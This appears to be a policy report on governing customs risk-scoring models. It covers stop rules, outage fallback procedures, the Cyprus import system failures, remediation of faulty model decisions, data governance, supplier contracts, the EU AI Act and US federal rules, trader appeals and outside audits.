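A stop rule specifies in advance which results will end a release and who will end it. Without one, managers who have spent a year on a model can explain away each week of bad results.

The rule below is for the port in the example, and its thresholds are illustrative. Each week, officers inspect the 450 declarations with the highest scores and another 100 drawn at random from the rest. Under the old model, the hit rate was 40% and random inspections found fraud 2% of the time.

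| Signal | Limit | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations without a valid score | More than 1% in any hour | Duty manager switches to the old model at once |
| Hit rate among the highest scores | Below 30% in a week | Duty manager switches to the old model the same day |
| Fraud in random inspections | 14 or more cases in 400 inspections over four weeks | Head of risk management suspends the new model unless the old one would have missed the same frauds |
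| Average clearance time | More than twice the normal time for a day | Duty manager starts the fallback procedure |
| A dangerous shipment that the model should have flagged | One case | Head of risk management reviews it within 24 hours and decides whether to suspend |

The limits allow for chance variation. If the true hit rate is 40%, the rate measured in 450 inspections will fall between about 35% and 45% in 19 weeks out of 20, so a result below 30% almost certainly reflects a real change.

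Random inspections are less precise. At a fraud rate of 2%, officers would expect 8 cases in 400 inspections over four weeks. Chance alone would produce 14 or more about 3% of the time, so a limit of 14 would cause roughly one false stop every two years. If the rate of missed fraud doubles, the rule has about a 73% chance of detecting the change in any four-week period. Cutting random inspections to 50 a week, with a limit of nine cases in 200, lowers that chance to about 40%.

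Switching back to the old model helps only if the new one caused the problem. When a new fraud scheme spreads, the old model may miss it too. The old model should therefore keep running in shadow mode after the new one is released, so that managers can check whether it would have flagged the frauds that random inspections uncovered.

To roll back to an earlier model, the administration also has to have kept that model, its threshold and the software that prepares its inputs. If the declaration form has changed in the meantime, the old model may not run.

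### Clearing goods while the system is down

If no version of the model can run, customs needs a fallback procedure, a prepared way of clearing goods by other means. It could divide the goods like this:

- **Urgent goods**, such as medicines and fresh food, go to the front of the queue for a manual document check, and officers open some of the boxes.
- **Ordinary goods from importers with long, clean records** leave against a deposit. Customs marks them for a later audit and still opens a random share.
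- **Goods that need a licence, and containers that customs had already selected for inspection**, wait until an officer has examined them.
- **Everything else** goes through fixed written rules and random selection, in order of arrival.

The division matters because backlogs outlast the outages that cause them. Suppose a port receives 1,000 declarations a day and can process only 400 by hand during an outage. After three days, 1,800 are waiting. If the restored system handles 1,200 a day, the backlog shrinks by 200 a day and takes nine days to clear. If customs had released 500 low-risk shipments a day against deposits during the outage, the backlog would have been 300 and cleared in a day and a half.

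Clearing everything during an outage avoids a queue, but smugglers who know this will happen have a reason to wait for an outage or pay somebody to cause one. Continuing random inspections through every outage removes much of that incentive. Holding everything is also risky, because an officer who decides the order of a long queue can sell places at the front. Customs should set the order in writing and log every exception.

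Officers can run a manual procedure only if they practise it. An administration could have them process a random 2% of declarations every week without seeing the software's scores or suggested codes, and then compare their decisions with the software's. Occasional drills would reveal weaknesses in the fallback plan, such as an emergency contact list stored on the system that has failed.

### Cyprus's automated import system

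Cyprus is a recent example of prolonged disruption. Its automated import system (AIS) validates and processes declarations, accounts for duty and clears goods, according to Cyprus Mail's *Customs workers go on strike* (2025). The system does not use AI. Most of what the press has reported about its faults comes from Christos Akaros, head of the association of customs agents. These agents file declarations for importers, and they went on strike over the launch.

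Cyprus was already late. EU law required a national import system by the end of 2023, and the European Commission had opened infringement proceedings, according to VATupdate's *EC infringement procedure France and Cyprus to deploy customs electronic systems* (2025). Akaros argued that users had received far too little training. The new system entered service on September 29, 2025. That day, agents worked by hand under an interim agreement and customs closed the old system to new entries, according to Cyprus Mail's *Customs agents ready for interim solution after strike ends* (2025). Closing the old system on the first day must have made it harder to return to.

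Ten days later, the system was displaying a cargo of 60.6 kg as 60 kg, Akaros told the paper in *New import system still malfunctioning clearances delayed up to threefold* (2025). The 1% error hardly matters for that cargo, but if a risk model received every weight without its decimals, a 1.6 kg parcel would appear to cost 60% more per kilogram than it did. Comparing each stored field with the original declaration in a test before launch would catch this kind of fault.

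Ten months after the launch, Akaros said that outages continued and that normal clearance times had tripled, Cyprus Mail reported. He said agents enter 85% of the information in the system, but nobody asked them to help specify the system. The agents sent a detailed list of faults in October 2025, and most of those faults remained. The agents have an interest in blaming the design, and customs does not appear to have published clearance times that would confirm or refute the tripling.

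Customs confirmed a serious outage in July 2026. Payments began to fail on a Friday, and the fault then spread to the wider import process, according to Politis' *Customs Glitch Snarls Cargo Clearances at Limassol Port*. The outage held up hundreds of imports, and goods that could spoil in the heat were among the main worries. Customs introduced backup procedures for payment by cash, cheque, transfer or card. OEB's *Contingency procedures for the collection of customs duties* (2026), a notice from the employers' federation, dates the announcement to Tuesday, July 14. For transfers and cards, the accounting office had to confirm the payment before goods could leave. The fallback replaced the failed step while still checking payment, but it would have helped more if it had been available on the first day.

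The Cayman Islands' customs service also had an outage. On July 25, 2026, it announced that it had resumed processing import declarations, according to *CBC Systems Restored and Fully Operational* (Parker, 2026).

### Correcting the decisions of a faulty version

Stopping a faulty model does not correct the decisions it has already influenced. To find them, customs needs a record of the model's version, inputs, score and threshold for every declaration. It can then score the same declarations again with a sound version.

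Suppose a faulty version ran for ten days and scored 20,000 declarations. A sound version would have flagged 1,000 of them, but the faulty one flagged only 600 of these and 400 others. Customs therefore released 400 shipments that it would normally have inspected. If 60 are still at the port, officers can examine them at once. If the usual hit rate is 40%, about 136 of the other 340 are fraudulent. Auditors can still use invoices and bank records to recover unpaid duty, but they are unlikely to find drugs once a container has been emptied. For the most dangerous categories, customs should alert the police and try to trace the goods.

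The 400 shipments that the faulty version flagged needlessly also matter, because their owners may have paid for storage. If the fault was in a valuation or classification model, some importers paid too much duty. Customs should calculate their refunds itself instead of waiting for claims, because importers may not know about the fault and have limited time to object. In the United States, for example, an importer normally has 180 days to protest after customs settles the final duty. Customs should also replace the old results in the training data with the corrected ones.

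Customs should warn other administrations that use the same product about the fault, as well as countries that the affected goods were travelling on to. The first warning can be limited to the product, the version, the dates and the kinds of goods involved. It should go through confidential channels, because a public description would help people exploit the fault in systems that had not yet been repaired.

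### Data governance and contracts

None of this works if the records are unreliable. Jo (2026), in *Data Governance as the Foundation for AI in Customs*, reports that many administrations try to adopt analytical models before they have arranged who controls their data. Jo manages BACUDA, the WCO's data analysis project, and names six parts of data governance:

1. strategy and policy
2. organisation and roles
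3. standards and metadata (shared definitions of what each field means)
4. data quality
5. security, privacy and ethics
6. monitoring and compliance

According to the WCO's *New E-Learning Course on Data Governance for Customs* (2026), administrations at BACUDA workshops repeatedly named the same obstacles, including inconsistent definitions and unclear responsibility for data quality. For example, one port might record "no fraud" only after officers open the box, while another records it whenever officers find nothing wrong in the documents. A model trained on data from both would treat the second port's unopened boxes as confirmed free of fraud. Someone must be responsible for defining that field and have the authority to make both ports follow the definition.

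Jo gives no measurements and bases the argument on the project's experience with its members. The Nigerian records with corrected values support the argument, since they may have distorted the tests of DATE. But an administration can start before its data is perfect, because a model in shadow mode can expose bad records at little risk. Poorer administrations may need outside help even for that. Panellists at a discussion reported in WCO's *Giving data the attention it deserves* called for closing the gap between administrations in data infrastructure and governance.

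When a company supplies the model, the contract determines whether customs can test and stop it. National Law Review reports that US federal agencies must include in their AI contracts the ability to monitor and evaluate a system's performance and risks regularly. Customs administrations elsewhere could ask for the same, and for more specific terms:

- Customs owns its declarations, scans and inspection results, and can export them in a usable format when the contract ends.
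- The supplier may not use these data to train products for other customers without permission.
- Customs, its auditors and an independent laboratory may test the exact version in use and read its logs.
- The supplier announces every update in advance, and customs may refuse it or return to the previous version.
- The supplier reports faults found at other customers within a fixed time.

The supplier may depend on other companies. Aslett and colleagues ask who is liable when one firm provides biased data, a second trains a language model on it, and a third sells the service that leads to an unjustified enforcement decision. The contract should require the supplier to name the companies it relies on and should extend audit rights to them. Otherwise, an auditor may be unable to examine the part that failed.

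### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include some systems used in law enforcement, but probably not most customs systems for targeting goods. Recital 59 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) excludes systems "specifically intended to be used for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities" from the law enforcement category.

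The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) distinguish administrative customs work from law enforcement by the task, not the name of the authority. Customs acts administratively when it handles import, export and transit procedures, and as law enforcement when it prevents or investigates crimes. A system used for law enforcement is high-risk only if it also matches one of five listed uses: assessing who may become a victim, using polygraphs, evaluating evidence, assessing whether a person will offend, and profiling people during criminal investigations.

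The table applies the draft to four customs uses. Only the first is the Commission's own example.

| Use | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| Scoring goods for breaches of product safety or food rules | Not high-risk |
| Searching container scans for drugs | Probably not high-risk, because none of the five uses covers searching goods |
| Profiling a self-employed importer in a smuggling investigation | High-risk, since the draft treats sole traders as natural persons |
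| Assessing the risk that a traveller poses on entry | Possibly high-risk under a separate category for border control |

The second row is the least certain. The Commission's example covers rules on food, product safety, intellectual property and similar matters, but does not mention drugs or weapons. A single risk score can also lead to an administrative check that ends in a prosecution. Calling a penalty "administrative" in national law does not settle the question either, because EU courts look at the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty.

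Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), an administration cannot avoid the high-risk category just by having an officer approve each output. Splitting a system into harmless-looking parts does not avoid it either, since the draft classifies connected parts by their combined purpose. However, the draft states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version.

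The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| December 2, 2027 | Requirements for the listed high-risk uses, including law enforcement and border control |
| August 2, 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities were already using |

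An older system has to comply sooner if its design changes significantly. The regulation gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated) reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

A customs administration whose models score only goods may therefore never have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements. Most of the tests and stop rules described above would then be voluntary unless other EU or national law requires them. Organisations that use AI systems of any risk level must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but under the amended text they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

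### US federal rules and the customs inventory

American rules depend on how an AI system's output is used, so they can cover customs decisions that the EU Act leaves out. The main text is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. According to Nextgov, it defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This definition could cover a model that decides whether a company may import but might exclude one that only suggests which boxes to open.

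Agencies must test high-impact AI before deployment and follow other minimum practices, according to ML Strategies (2025). The OMB memorandum also requires agencies to have a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that does not perform at an appropriate level, and to stop using it if they can't properly reduce the risk. An agency applying this rule to a customs model would still need to choose its own thresholds to tell when performance was no longer appropriate.

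Agencies can avoid the minimum practices in two ways. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, but the agency must report and publish the waiver, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. Pilots of limited size and length are also exempt, although agencies should still apply the practices where practicable, according to FedScoop. A limited release at one port could qualify as a pilot. This is a weakness because goods the model wrongly clears at that port are as dangerous as those wrongly cleared elsewhere.

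Agencies also publish inventories of their AI. One CBP entry, reproduced in DHS AI Explorer's *Open Source and Social Media Analysis*, describes a tool that searches public sources for possible violations of immigration and customs law. The entry lists the tool as deployed and high-impact, and states that an officer reviews the results and that the output is not the sole basis for any decision. The output could still be the main basis, so this assurance does not show how often officers depart from it.

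The inventory covers only unclassified and non-sensitive uses, according to DHS AI Explorer's *Glossary*, so some targeting models may be missing. FedScoop found that the Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent, seemed to make heavy use of a process for exempting systems presumed to be high-impact under the rules. In a later version of the inventory, the entry for one high-impact tool no longer included any of the fields on safeguards, which had previously read only "in-progress".

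In slides for Asia-Pacific customs officials in 2025, CBP listed automated clearance for trusted traders among its AI applications and cited benefits such as speed and lower costs. The slides do not mention testing, error rates or shutdown, which matter most when goods leave without an officer looking at them.

### A trader's right to reasons and appeal

Importers' rights come mostly from trade and customs law, which applies whether or not customs used AI. Article 4 of the WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement entitles anyone who receives an administrative decision from customs to an appeal or review by a higher or independent authority, a court, or both. Customs must also give that person the reasons for the decision. Under the Customs Valuation Agreement, an importer can request a written explanation of how customs determined the value (Article 16) and appeal without penalty (Article 11).

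Telling an importer that "the system flagged it" would not meaningfully satisfy these rules, because the importer cannot contest such a reason. A usable reason names the evidence, such as the comparable goods or the legal note that excludes the declared code. The official who hears the appeal must also be free to disregard the model's output, which was one of the points in dispute in Ghana.

These rights do little for an importer who is inspected too often. They cover decisions that affect a person's legal rights or obligations, and selecting a shipment for inspection usually isn't such a decision. An honest trader could go through 50 needless inspections and have nothing to appeal. The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't help here either, since it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems.

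Customs could offer such traders a review without revealing their scores. An official would check the trader's record for errors, such as another company's offence or clean inspections that nobody entered, and correct them. Aslett and colleagues include a similar safeguard in their 40 questions for assessing an AI system, one of which is whether there is a way to redress unintended outcomes.

### Outside audits and the case for secrecy

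Public audits of customs AI are scarce. The closest is GAO's work on American border scanners, which covers CBP's inspection process and its plans for installing the machines. Officers review the scans, so the work is a poor guide to how accurately software reads them. No national audit office appears to have published a test of how much fraud or contraband a customs AI system misses.

Administrations have good reason to be cautious about publishing such results. A smuggler who knew that a model rarely flags a certain product, or that a scanner reads one type of cargo badly, would exploit that weakness. Traders who knew the exact price below which a declaration looks suspicious could declare just above it.

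But this objection applies to some facts much more than others. Customs can publish a system's purpose, the responsible official, the number of appeals and the share that succeeded without helping anyone hide goods. It can also announce that it inspects a random share of all shipments, because knowing this does not help a trader predict which ones. Thresholds, model inputs and detection rates for each type of cargo should stay confidential. Aslett and colleagues similarly recommend publishing an inventory of AI uses that leaves out those whose disclosure would harm national security.

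Outside auditors with confidential access could examine the system in ways the public cannot. They could run the model on cases with known answers, draw their own random sample of cleared shipments, and check whether managers obeyed their stop rule. They could then publish their overall verdict and give the details only to customs and a parliamentary committee. This works only if the auditors have the technical skill to run these tests and the head of customs cannot dismiss them. If customs chooses which version of the model and which shipments they see, a favourable verdict would give traders and taxpayers little assurance.
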